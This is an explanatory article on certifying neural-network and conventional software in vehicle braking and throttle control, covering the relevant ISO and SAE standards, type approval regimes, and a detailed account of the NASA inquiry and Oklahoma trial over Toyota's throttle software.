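# Certifying learned components in safety-critical vehicle control systems

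## What certification means for vehicle software, and what a learned component changes

Modern cars brake, steer and accelerate through electronic control units, small computers that turn sensor readings and pedal movements into commands for motors, valves and pumps. Programmers wrote most of the software on these computers as explicit rules, but a growing part of it consists of learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers set by training on data. Certification loosely refers to several procedures by which an outside assessor, a government or the manufacturer declares such software, or the vehicle that contains it, fit for the road. Those procedures developed around written rules and parts that break, and neither describes a neural network well.

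### One braking decision, from camera to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in a town and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Braking hard on dry asphalt, at about 8 metres per second squared, the car needs roughly 12 metres to stop. That leaves about 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the car starts to slow.

The camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers. Perception software turns the image, often together with radar readings, into a list of objects with a type, position and speed for each. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point, which in this case ends in a stop. Control software converts the trajectory into a requested deceleration, and the brake control unit builds up pressure at the wheels while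 reading the wheel-speed sensors to keep the tyres from locking. Standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving in much the same way. It lists the detection and classification of objects and events, the planning of manoeuvres, and the control of steering and speed among the parts of the "dynamic driving task", and leaves out the choice of destination and route.

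Learned components are best suited to perception, because nobody has found a good way to specify by hand what a pedestrian looks like. For prediction and planning, some developers use networks, some use written rules, and some use both. A more radical design replaces all these stages with one network that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. Such a network doesn't have to produce a list of objects, which is where an engineer would naturally check whether it detected the pedestrian. The brake control unit at the end of the chain usually still runs conventional code.

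Networks also estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied one that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from measurements such as voltage and temperature. The estimate also matters for braking, because an electric car slows partly by feeding energy back into the battery, and a full battery cannot take it. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging. The most severe hazard in their case study is the battery venting gas into the passenger compartment.

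### Behaviour that comes from data

A pedestrian detector starts out as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which begin at random values. People go through a large collection of images and mark the pedestrians in them. For each image x and its marked answer y, a training program computes the network's output f(x) and scores the error with a formula called the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the N examples,

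(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and repeats this many thousands of times. Pedestrians enter that sum only through the examples. No engineer at any point writes down what separates a person from a post.

A programmer might write a rule that requests full braking if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds and the radar confirms the object. A reviewer can ask where the 1.5 came from, trace the rule back to a requirement, and look for cases the programmer forgot. Much of conventional software assurance consists of this kind of work. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO 26262, the functional safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls for a specification of software safety requirements and for verification of each software unit. A neural network's readable source code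 contains only the arithmetic, so a line-by-line review can confirm that the multiplications are correct but can't show how the network will behave when the sun is low.

Skoglund and colleagues call such models largely opaque, meaning that an assessor can neither inspect them nor use formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program) to determine whether they meet their safety requirements. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) makes a slightly narrower claim, that the networks used for perception do not admit formal verification "by conventional methods". The narrower wording seems safer. Part of the difficulty would remain with any proof technique, because a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and "pedestrian" has no exact definition in terms of pixels.

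That leaves mostly testing. A network generalises if it gives right answers on inputs it was not trained on, and developers estimate this by holding back some of the marked images and counting the errors on them. The count helps predict performance on images from the same source. If those images all came from dry summer streets, a good score is little evidence of how the network will perform in wet snow. Skoglund and colleagues warn of unpredictable behaviour in rare conditions that depart from the training data. They add that the data reflect the conditions at the time of collection, so somebody has to keep checking, once the cars are in use, that the training assumptions still hold. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, it is still an open research problem how to build a convincing safety argument for a network that meets road conditions absent from its training data.

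Updates make certification harder. When developers retrain a network to fix one weakness, nearly every weight may change, so the old test results no longer apply to the component in the car. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* points out that ISO 26262 assumes functions stay fixed after production and has no set process for re-certifying safety claims when a manufacturer changes braking or steering software over the air. UN Regulation No. 156, on the management of software updates, only partly fills that gap.

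### Three reasons why the car did not brake

Go back to the pedestrian, and suppose that the car drives on. Investigators could find three quite different kinds of cause.

A solder joint in the brake control unit may have cracked, so the valve never received current. This is a random hardware fault. Engineers can't predict when a given joint will fail, but they can estimate how often such joints fail and add a second circuit or a self-test.

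Or the programmers may have made a design error, which the standards call a systematic fault. For example, the brake software might discard any request that arrives while it is still processing an earlier one. Every car with that version would have the flaw from the day it leaves the factory, and so would a spare copy of the control unit.

In the remaining case, the hardware works and the code does what its developers intended, but low sun behind the pedestrian washed out the camera image and the detector reported an empty road. This is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is its triggering condition. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers both insufficient performance, as here, and insufficient specification, as when the engineers never listed overturned trailers among the things to brake for. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards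 body BSI, describes the subject as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. ISO 26262, by contrast, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, whether caused by a random hardware failure or a systematic failure.

A learned component can suffer from any of these. Radiation can flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights, and a training script can mix up two labels. But the low-sun case is the most characteristic of learned components, and the remedies for the others do little against it. Two identical networks given the same washed-out image, for example, will both classify the road as empty. The categories also overlap. If the training images contained hardly any wheelchair users and the detector misses one, an engineer could reasonably call that either a design error in data collection or a performance insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*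 (2024), covers all these kinds of error in AI elements. Skoglund and colleagues describe it as a companion to the two older standards, to be used with one or both depending on the function.

### Three things called certification

ISO's *Conformity assessment* strictly defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes requirements but does not certify anything, so a manufacturer has to go to an outside certification body. For vehicle software, the requirements often come from ISO 26262. The standard's vocabulary, in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), distinguishes an audit, which examines a process, from an assessment, which examines whether a characteristic of the system or one of its elements achieves the standard's objectives. A supplier that advertises "ISO 26262 certified" could therefore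 be referring to a process, a chip or a whole braking system, and readers can only tell which from the scope of the certificate.

A government authority grants type approval before a vehicle is sold. In the European Union, Regulation 2018/858 governs type approval for new vehicles, systems and components and incorporates UN vehicle regulations, according to a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2025). The manufacturer has to demonstrate to a national authority that the vehicle or system complies. RDW, the Dutch authority, describes a comprehensive testing procedure that includes tests on public roads. For technology that no existing rule covers, a member state can apply to the Commission for an exemption on the manufacturer's behalf. If a majority in the responsible EU committee agrees, the exemption applies throughout the Union. Otherwise, it applies only in the country that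 applied, though other member states can choose to adopt it.

Treaties determine whether other countries accept an approval. Under a 1958 UN agreement, each member accepts without further checks vehicles that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China are not part of that agreement and belong instead to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The UN vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 by two separate votes, one under each agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

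The United States has no type approval for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) states that the agency does not certify any vehicle. The law requires the manufacturer to exercise "reasonable care" in certifying, with civil penalties for violations, and NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. A car can therefore reach American buyers before any official has examined its software. The manufacturer's certificate covers only the applicable federal standards, so it is not evidence that the software conforms to ISO 26262.

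Vehicle "standards" may be legally binding or voluntary. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are law, while ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, and SAE International describes the use of J3016 as "entirely voluntary". ISO/PAS 8800 is not yet a full International Standard. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification and already lists it for revision. A voluntary standard can still become binding on a company if a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator writes it into a rule.

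### Safety cases and operational design domains

Because this software is so hard to inspect, regulators and engineers increasingly ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft UN rules, notes that the drafters chose this approach over a single performance threshold for every vehicle.

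For the braking function, the top claim might be that the car, when driving at 50 km/h or less, stops in time for pedestrians who step out at least 30 metres ahead. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the brakes reach 8 metres per second squared and that the detector reports a pedestrian soon enough and often enough. Measurements on a test track can support the claim about the brakes almost completely. The claim about the detector rests on test images and on the unstated premise that those images resemble the streets where customers will drive. If that premise is false, the claim may be wrong even though the detector's score on the test images is accurate.

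Engineers can make the premise more manageable by restricting the conditions in which the system drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which they designed a driving function, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather with good lane markings. The edge of an ODD is less clear in practice than on paper. In another SAE example, a system that needs visible lane lines uses a map and the car in front to get through a short faded stretch, and asks the human to take over only when the lines stay missing. An ODD also describes conditions in terms that people find natural, but a network may be sensitive to different features. A person in an odd costume on a clear day is inside almost any urban ODD, whether or not the training images included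 anyone like that.

### Who must react when the system errs

J3016 sorts driving functions into six levels according to how the human and the system share the work. For safety assurance, the most important question is who has to act when the system gets something wrong.

| Level | What the system does while active | Who must react when it errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most a warning or momentary intervention | Driver |
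| 1 | Steering or speed, but not both | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | The whole driving task, within its ODD | The system, or a person who takes over on request or after an evident vehicle failure |
| 4 | The whole driving task and any emergency stop, within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | The same, without ODD limits | The system |

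Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. If adaptive cruise control fails to keep its distance in a curve, the driver is responsible for noticing and braking, even if they have stopped paying attention. Automatic emergency braking also assists the driver, but SAE International places it outside Levels 1 to 5 because it acts only momentarily. At Level 3 and above, the function is an automated driving system (ADS).

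An SAE level records how the manufacturer chose to divide roles. SAE International states that nobody can determine the level by observing the car, so a higher number is not evidence of better driving. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the scheme is still the most widely used, although it does not always give users, manufacturers and policymakers the clarity they need, and that a clearly better replacement is hard to find.

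A learned component's typical error is hardest to handle at Level 3. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues one. The pedestrian at 30 metres leaves only 1.3 seconds, and a detector that reports an empty road gives the system no reason to issue a request at all. An attentive driver might still catch the mistake at Level 2, but at Level 3 nobody is required to watch the road, so another part of the system has to catch it.

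## Toyota's throttle software: the NASA inquiry and the Oklahoma trial, 2009 to 2014

Car electronics have long used one part of a system to catch another part's errors. The throttle control in Toyota's cars of the 2000s had several layers of such checks, all in conventional hardware and hand-written software, with no neural network. A government study, a jury trial and hundreds of lawsuits centered on whether these checks worked. NASA's engineers and the plaintiffs' experts could both read the main processor's code, but they came to different conclusions, and much of the dispute was about what evidence could settle the matter.

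### From the pedal to the throttle

The power of a petrol engine depends mainly on how much air it takes in. The throttle valve, a plate in the intake, controls the airflow by turning, and in older cars a mechanical linkage connects it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the linkage with electronics in the 2002 model year Camry, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). Sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer called the engine control module calculates how far the throttle should open, and an electric motor turns the plate. The same computer controls fuel injection and ignition, but errors there add little power, so NASA concentrated on the throttle.

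The designers included several safeguards in case parts failed. The pedal has two position sensors, and if one fails, a "limp home" mode keeps the throttle within about 15 degrees of its idle position. If either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, another function cuts fuel to limit the engine to 2,500 revolutions per minute, regardless of the throttle's position. A second chip monitors the main processor, and a watchdog timer restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting the timer.

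Drivers also have the brakes, and NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable them. But the brakes use engine vacuum to amplify the driver's effort, and pumping the pedal while the throttle is wide open depletes that vacuum. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who testified against Toyota, cites measurements by NHTSA, a government agency, of the force needed to hold a car against a wide-open throttle. The force was between 15 and 44 pounds with vacuum and averaged 175 pounds without it.

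### Floor mats and sticking pedals

In March 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation into Lexus ES350 cars after five complaints. Suspicion first fell on a thick rubber floor mat that could trap the accelerator pedal, rather than on the software. Toyota recalled 55,000 mats that September, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation timeline (2019). On 28 August 2009 an ES350 on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego at around 100 mph, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three others, while one of the passengers was on the phone to the emergency services. The car had a mat from a different Lexus model, and its previous driver had told the dealership about a trapped pedal.

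Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles for pedal entrapment in October 2009. In January 2010 it recalled another 2.3 million because some pedals could stick, and then added 1.1 million to the entrapment recall. The Department of Transportation puts the total at nearly eight million.

Both defects physically hold the pedal down, and the electronics then open the throttle as designed. Neither recall covered the 2005 Camry, the model at issue in both the NASA inquiry and the Oklahoma trial. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked whether software might also be to blame, and by March NHTSA had brought in NASA.

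NASA first examined complaints to NHTSA, which had received 426,911 from vehicle owners between 2000 and 2010, covering all makes. Reviewers classified 9,698 of them, about 2.3 percent, as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. If the electronic throttle were a common cause, complaints should have jumped as Toyota introduced it in one model after another, but NASA saw no such pattern. Complaints increased slightly for a few models, declined slightly for some and did not change for others, though they did rise after publicity.

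This is decent evidence against a frequent electronic fault but much weaker evidence against a rare one. Owners reported unintended acceleration only about once per 100,000 vehicles per year, and NASA warned that voluntary reports may not support accurate estimates of rates or trends.

### Four months with the source code

NASA's software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 at a Toyota office in Torrance, California, and later also at a law firm's offices in San Jose. Toyota controlled both places and provided the computers. The engineers agreed not to remove source code or design documents, and they encrypted their own tools and intermediate results. Toyota flew in its specialists to answer questions, and the team submitted more than 100 formal requests. Few outsiders get such access to a carmaker's software, but the team depended on Toyota for much of what it knew about the hardware,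 and this became important at the trial.

The software appendix to the NASA report sorts possible causes into four classes. Coding defects are programming errors. Algorithm flaws are mistakes in the design logic that remain even when the code implements it correctly. The software consists of small programs called tasks that take turns on one processor, and task interference occurs when they disturb each other's data. Insufficient fault protection means that the checks miss a fault that arises elsewhere.

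NASA looked for coding defects with static analysis, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The team used three tools as well as compiler warnings because different tools find different problems, and the results hardly overlapped. One tool, Coverity, issued 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. NASA regarded a rate near one as a sign of a well-managed project. Another, CodeSonar, flagged 962 places where the program might write past the end of a memory area. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration. The third tool, Uno, found that the code wrote 17 bytes to an array with room for 16, which was harmless.

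Task interference was harder to rule out. A global variable is a memory location that any part of a program can read or change, and NASA counted 11,528 changeable ones shared in the Camry's software. If a task reads such a variable and a more urgent task interrupts and changes it, the first task can resume and overwrite the newer value with one based on old data. Ruling this out requires checking every access to every variable, which Toyota told NASA it had done by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check could take 17 to 34 weeks, longer than its whole software study, so it inspected only a small random sample and found no discrepancies in it.

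The most rigorous method was model checking with a program called Spin. An engineer writes a model of the software and a property that must always hold, and Spin searches every possible sequence of steps for one that violates the property. If it completes the search and finds none, the property is proved for that model. NASA's example of an ideal property was that the throttle should never be wide open unless the driver has fully depressed the pedal.

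Checking the throttle system as a whole would have required a model of it and of everything that feeds into it. Toyota had no such simulation, and NASA had no time to build one, so the team checked six smaller pieces. The model checker Spin verified three of them, including the mechanism that blocks interruptions while a task updates shared data. That proof applies only where the programmers used the mechanism, and NASA found shared variables that tasks of different priority accessed without it. The check of the routine that calibrates the pedal's released position was inconclusive. The models of sensor input and of the signal to the throttle motor showed potential problems, but all of these involved delays that NASA considered unrealistic, and the team couldn't connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

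To look for flaws in the algorithms, NASA's engineers rebuilt the main throttle functions as executable models in Simulink, a simulation environment, and compared the models with test benches and real cars. They simulated sudden changes in the pedal signals, and tried to get the cruise control to switch on by itself or fail to cancel. Late in the study they also got Toyota's actual main-processor code to run outside the car. Its diagnostic behaviour matched the models' point by point, but there was time only for intermediate results. Toyota's engineers told NASA that they had no setup for testing the whole program, which ruled out generating large numbers of tests automatically.

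Finally, NASA examined whether the software finishes its calculations on time, since many tasks must run every few milliseconds. It used a tool called aiT to compute the longest time that individual functions could take, and the results were always below 10 percent of the available time. However, aiT could not represent tasks interrupting one another, its model of Toyota's proprietary processor was only approximate, and the analysis of every function in the sample needed manual help. NASA left one function unanalysed and listed further timing work that it had not been able to do.

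That function was recursive, meaning that it called itself, in this case through other functions. Each call takes up space on the stack, an area of memory for temporary data that held 4,096 bytes in the Camry. Toyota had used a tool to calculate the maximum stack use, which came to 1,688 bytes, or 41 percent. But according to its manual, the tool cannot work if a program contains recursion. Toyota replied that it had left more than double the calculated space, and that an overflow would eventually cause a restart, which had never happened in testing. Safety-critical software usually avoids recursion. NASA noted that nobody had analysed the other two places where the Camry's code used it.

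### A guarded conclusion and a confident announcement

NASA described two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without leaving a trouble code. In one, two separate faults in the pedal sensors together produce a signal that looks valid. This was somewhat plausible, because the team found a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow on tin-plated metal, bridging the two sensor outputs in a pedal from a complainant's car. A second fault would still have to occur with the right electrical resistance and timing. If such faults were common, Toyota's warranty records should have contained many pedal trouble codes, but they did not.

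In the other scenario, the main processor malfunctions and the monitoring doesn't detect it. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way this could start and found none. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints, but wrote that a lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove that a modern car's electronics and software are free of errors. Toyota's own tests, which covered about 35 million miles of driving between 2005 and 2010, did not change this assessment.

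Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood summarised the result in February 2011 by saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The same press release quoted Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA work, as saying that NASA had found no evidence of such a cause. LaHood's stronger claim would follow only if NASA's search could be relied on to find any cause that existed, and NASA had said explicitly that it could not.

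NHTSA published its own report at the same time, drawing on crash investigations and on event data recorders, which store a car's speed and pedal use around a crash. The report led the agency to research whether better pedal design could reduce the number of drivers who press the wrong pedal. NASA also accepted that pedal errors cause some of these events, but said the available data were insufficient to estimate how many.

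### Barr's account of a stuck throttle

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when the car failed to slow down. It ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout took five months to recover from her injuries. The resulting lawsuit reached a jury in October 2013. The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an embedded-software consultant. He and three colleagues had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months in a guarded room in Maryland. The slides he showed in court were titled *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*.

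Barr's account, all of which is plaintiffs' evidence, starts with a change in memory. The operating system keeps a record of which tasks should run, and if a single bit in that record flips, one task can stop while the rest continue, which Barr called task death. Stray radiation can flip a bit, and so can a programming error that writes to the wrong address. A stack overflow can also do this, because the operating system's data sat directly beyond the stack in the Camry's memory.

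One of the Camry's 24 software tasks was known as Task X because the court kept its real name secret. It read the accelerator pedal, calculated how far the throttle should open, and stored the result in a global variable. A different task read that number and drove the throttle motor. If Task X stopped running, the motor task kept using the last stored number, so the throttle stayed where it was and neither the pedal nor the cruise control switches had any effect. If corruption also changed the stored number, the throttle could open further. Toyota's software kept a second copy of many critical variables to detect such changes, but not of this one.

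Barr went through the layers of protection that should then have taken over. All five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, including limp home and the fuel cut, were part of Task X and stopped when it did. Task X also set most of the trouble codes, so a mechanic might find nothing afterwards. The watchdog should have restarted the processor, but a hardware timer routine kept resetting the watchdog whether or not the other tasks were running. The watchdog was designed to detect overload, and the death of a task reduces the processor's load. In the plaintiffs' tests, the watchdog responded to the death of only one of the 24 tasks, one that runs every millisecond.

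The monitor chip was the remaining safeguard, but Barr said three of its checks were useless after Task X died because the chip no longer had any information about what the driver wanted. A fourth check compared the brake pedal's state with the state that the main processor reported. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, the two no longer matched, and the chip cut the engine's power. But a driver whose foot was already on the brake then, even lightly, had to lift it off completely before the check would act, which few people would do in a car that wasn't slowing down.

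Vehicle tests supported this part of the account. In one, Task X died with the cruise control set to 68 mph, and the car accelerated past 90 mph with no fail-safe acting for 30 seconds. In another, the task died at about 45 mph while the driver had a foot on the brake, and again nothing intervened for more than 30 seconds. The tests are good evidence of what happens after Task X dies, but they do not show how often it dies in ordinary use.

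Barr also argued that Toyota could never have solved the problem by testing. Each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and each task can die in thousands of different driving situations. In his list of single-task deaths, 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test, although several of these tasks only fire a spark plug, and losing one would presumably just make the engine run badly. Barr proposed that the monitor chip restart the main processor if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. This rule was in line with E-Gas, an industry scheme for layered throttle monitoring, and the chip already had the necessary signals and memory.

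Barr's findings contradict NASA's on several points of fact.

| Point | NASA, 2011 | Barr, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack use, leaving out recursion | 41 percent | 94 percent |
| Hardware error correction for the main memory | Present | Absent in the 2005 Camry |
| Second copies of critical variables | Protect the throttle control variables | Missing for the throttle command and for operating system data |
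| The monitor chip's software | Not reviewed | Reviewed; does not detect every malfunction of the main processor |

Barr said that Toyota's stack calculation had missed about 350 functions and the space the operating system needs to switch between tasks. With 94 percent of the stack in use, roughly 250 bytes would remain. The stack would not yet overflow, so his argument depends on recursion using up the rest. Toyota had assured NASA that recursion could occur no more than once on any path through the code, but NASA traced one function by hand and found that it recursed twice.

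The point about memory matters more for judging how reliable NASA's study is. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit, and NASA listed it among the system's protections against radiation. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, quotes Barr's testimony that the 2005 Camry had no such hardware, and reports that Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did. If both claims are true, NASA drew a reasonable conclusion from false information, and reading the source code more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

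### From a possible cause to the cause of one crash

Showing that software could open a throttle does not prove that it did so on a particular ramp in Oklahoma. Barr acknowledged in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. There was also very little evidence to examine. NASA had noted that the car stored no record of the software's state before such an event, and that the 2005 Camry's event data recorder saved nothing from before a crash. Restarting the car would have cleared the fault.

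The plaintiffs therefore argued by elimination. Photographs showed no sign of a mat trapping the pedal, inspections found no mechanical fault, and there was testimony that the driver was alert and braking. After Bookout pulled the parking brake, the car left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the other. An expert calculated that it should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. "More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in an American civil case.

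Toyota said that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and realised it too late. The skid marks alone don't rule this out, because a driver who has just noticed her mistake will also brake. They fit the plaintiffs' version better if the stopping-distance calculation is right. The plaintiffs' lawyer Graham Esdale said afterwards that the verdict rested partly on those marks, which suggests that the jury may not have had to follow every detail of the software argument.

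Before the trial, a Toyota spokeswoman said there were "no real-world scenarios" in which the company's electronics could cause unintended acceleration (Claims Journal, 2013). Toyota's software expert came from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. According to Koopman, the expert essentially testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The first claim is somewhat plausible, because nobody had shown that Task X had ever stopped running outside a test. The second is hard to defend for a fault that also stops the fail-safes.

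Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs, claimed that Toyota's expert had not rebutted ten chapters of Barr's analysis, but his count is not independent. Barr's slides and the testimony of both plaintiffs' experts are online, while most of Toyota's expert evidence is not, apart from a public report by Exponent. The published record therefore covers the plaintiffs' case in much more detail.

Engineers have continued to argue about the case. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), an exchange on a system safety mailing list, one participant suggested that the trial evidence showed plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration, but did not directly link them to Bookout's crash. That seems fair, though the car kept no record that could have provided a direct link.

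Roderick Chapman (2017) told the same list, in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, that David Cummings had later disputed the plaintiffs' case in print and that Koopman had published a rebuttal. The replies went against Cummings. Peter Ladkin (2017), a safety researcher in Bielefeld, called his arguments poor. Another contributor argued that Toyota had had every opportunity to refute the experts' evidence in court and had failed to. These brief judgements by fellow engineers don't settle the technical questions, and a company can have many reasons for fighting a case the way it does.

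### Architecture and process as evidence

Because neither side could reconstruct what had happened inside the computer, much of the trial was about how Toyota had designed and developed the system. Koopman, who had not seen the source code, concentrated on this in his testimony. NASA had explicitly left it out of its study, which did not evaluate Toyota's standards and processes for managing hazards.

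Koopman's main objection was to single points of failure, parts whose failure alone can make the system unsafe. Engineers avoid them by dividing a system into fault containment regions, so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. One region can check another, but engineers cannot rely on a region to check itself, because the same fault may have disabled the check. By this principle, putting the fail-safes in Task X was a mistake even if Task X never dies. Koopman found a similar weakness in the hardware. The two pedal sensors were separate, but both signals passed through one input circuit on one chip, so a fault there could corrupt both in the same way.

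An estimate in Koopman's slides explains why he considered this more than a theoretical concern. Published figures put hardware faults at one per 10,000 to 100,000 hours for each chip, and perhaps 2 percent of them are dangerous. At the favourable end this makes 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and Koopman assumed that each runs for an hour a day:

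430,000 × 365 = 157 million hours per year

157 × 0.2 ≈ 31 dangerous faults per year

That is about one every twelve days, from a single model year. The fail-safes would catch some of them, and Koopman presents the numbers as approximate. At the same rate, Toyota's 35 million miles of road tests could reveal little about these faults. At an average of 30 mph, that distance takes about 1.2 million hours, and the expected number of dangerous faults in that time is about 0.25. The test results would probably have been the same whether or not the fail-safes could handle such a fault.

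According to Koopman, Toyota developed the software without formal specifications, configuration management or a bug-tracking system, and reviewed only some of the modules, informally. Toyota did not have the source code for the monitor chip, which its supplier Denso had developed. The function that calculated the throttle angle was about 1,300 lines long, and there was no plan to test it separately. In a 2007 email that Barr read to the jury, a Toyota employee wrote that failsafe technology was not part of the engineering division's "DNA".

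Counts of coding-rule violations give some indication of how disciplined the programmers were, but they are a poor measure of danger. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) publishes voluntary rules for programming in C, and NASA counted 7,134 violations of the 35 rules it checked. Three rules about macros, a kind of textual shorthand, account for 7,037 of them. Barr checked the full set of rules and found more than 80,000 violations. Koopman cites a ratio of one major bug for every 30 violations, from data on Toyota's entertainment software. Applied to Barr's count, that ratio would predict about 2,700 major bugs in the throttle software, which is hard to believe. The point about Task X does not depend on these counts.

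No law required Toyota to follow the MISRA rules or any other software safety standard. The company certified its own cars, and Koopman points out that the federal standards did not cover the usual topics of software safety. ISO 26262, with its graded safety requirements, first appeared in 2011, too late for a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs instead compared Toyota's work with what careful engineers did at the time. They could point to MISRA's 1994 development guidelines and to similar standards for railways, aircraft and medical devices.

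### Verdict, settlements and fines

The jury had to decide a product liability claim and, for Bookout, also a deceit claim, as the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* shows. On 24 October 2013 it awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which Oklahoma law requires for punitive damages, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Oklahoma jury hits Toyota with $3 million in compensatory damages* (2013). Bookout and the Schwarz estate each received half. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could consider punitive damages, so no appeal court examined the evidence.

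The jury had accepted, on the balance of probabilities, that defects in the throttle system caused one death. Its verdict was not a technical finding about every Toyota with similar software, and Toyota continued to deny that the system was flawed. The practical consequences were larger than the award. About 500 personal injury cases were still pending at the time, by Barr's count in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The federal courts put further trials on hold, and Toyota began to settle cases in large numbers during 2014. In December 2012 it had already agreed to pay $1.6 billion to owners who said the affair had reduced the value of their cars, though it did not accept their claims.

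The criminal case against Toyota concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software. In March 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal investigation into whether it had misled consumers about these defects. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, during which an independent reviewer would examine Toyota's safety processes. NHTSA's civil penalties, $48.8 million in 2010, also concerned the timing of recalls rather than software.

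### New rules and later complaints

When the Department of Transportation released NASA's report, it was already waiting for a broader study from the National Academy of Sciences, which appeared in January 2012 as *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. The study's committee considered NHTSA justified in closing the Toyota investigation, given the evidence it had. But the committee also found that the agency needed much more expertise in electronics and software, and recommended a standing panel of outside specialists. Toyota's critics largely agreed that the agency lacked expertise. Safety Research & Strategies complained that NHTSA's defects office had no software engineers during the Toyota investigations.

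The department had also announced a rule on brake override, a function that closes the throttle when the driver presses both pedals. In NASA's tests, the limp home mode did the same and gave broad protection whatever had caused the acceleration. NHTSA proposed the rule in 2012 and later withdrew it, after manufacturers had voluntarily fitted the function to nearly all new cars. Whether brake override helps against a software fault depends on where it runs. According to Koopman, the brake override of the 2010 Camry was part of Task X.

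Software can cause unintended acceleration. In 2014 Honda recalled hybrid cars in Japan because a fault in their control software could make them accelerate unexpectedly. Koopman cites Honda's handling of the problem as a sign that the industry had become more careful. Honda had identified the fault and could correct it, but nobody managed to do this for the Camry in the Oklahoma case.

Complaints about Teslas led to the opposite result. A 2019 petition asked NHTSA to investigate and recall the cars for sudden unintended acceleration, and the agency refused in January 2021. It found no fault in the pedals, motor control or brakes that had contributed to the crashes. Where recorded data were available, they indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Investigators of the 2005 Camry had no such data from the moments before a crash. However, the recordings show the pedal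 position as the car's electronics measured it. If a fault made both pedal sensors report a press that never happened, the log would still record one, so investigators also have to establish that the two sensor circuits cannot fail together.

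## The functional safety standard and why neural networks did not fit it, 2011 to 2018

ISO 26262, which came too late for the 2005 Camry, adapts IEC 61508, an older general standard for safety-related electronics. Its procedure is top-down. Engineers list what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, grade each hazard, and then develop every part that could contribute to that hazard as strictly as its grade requires. This procedure suits a throttle controller well but is hard to apply to a neural network.

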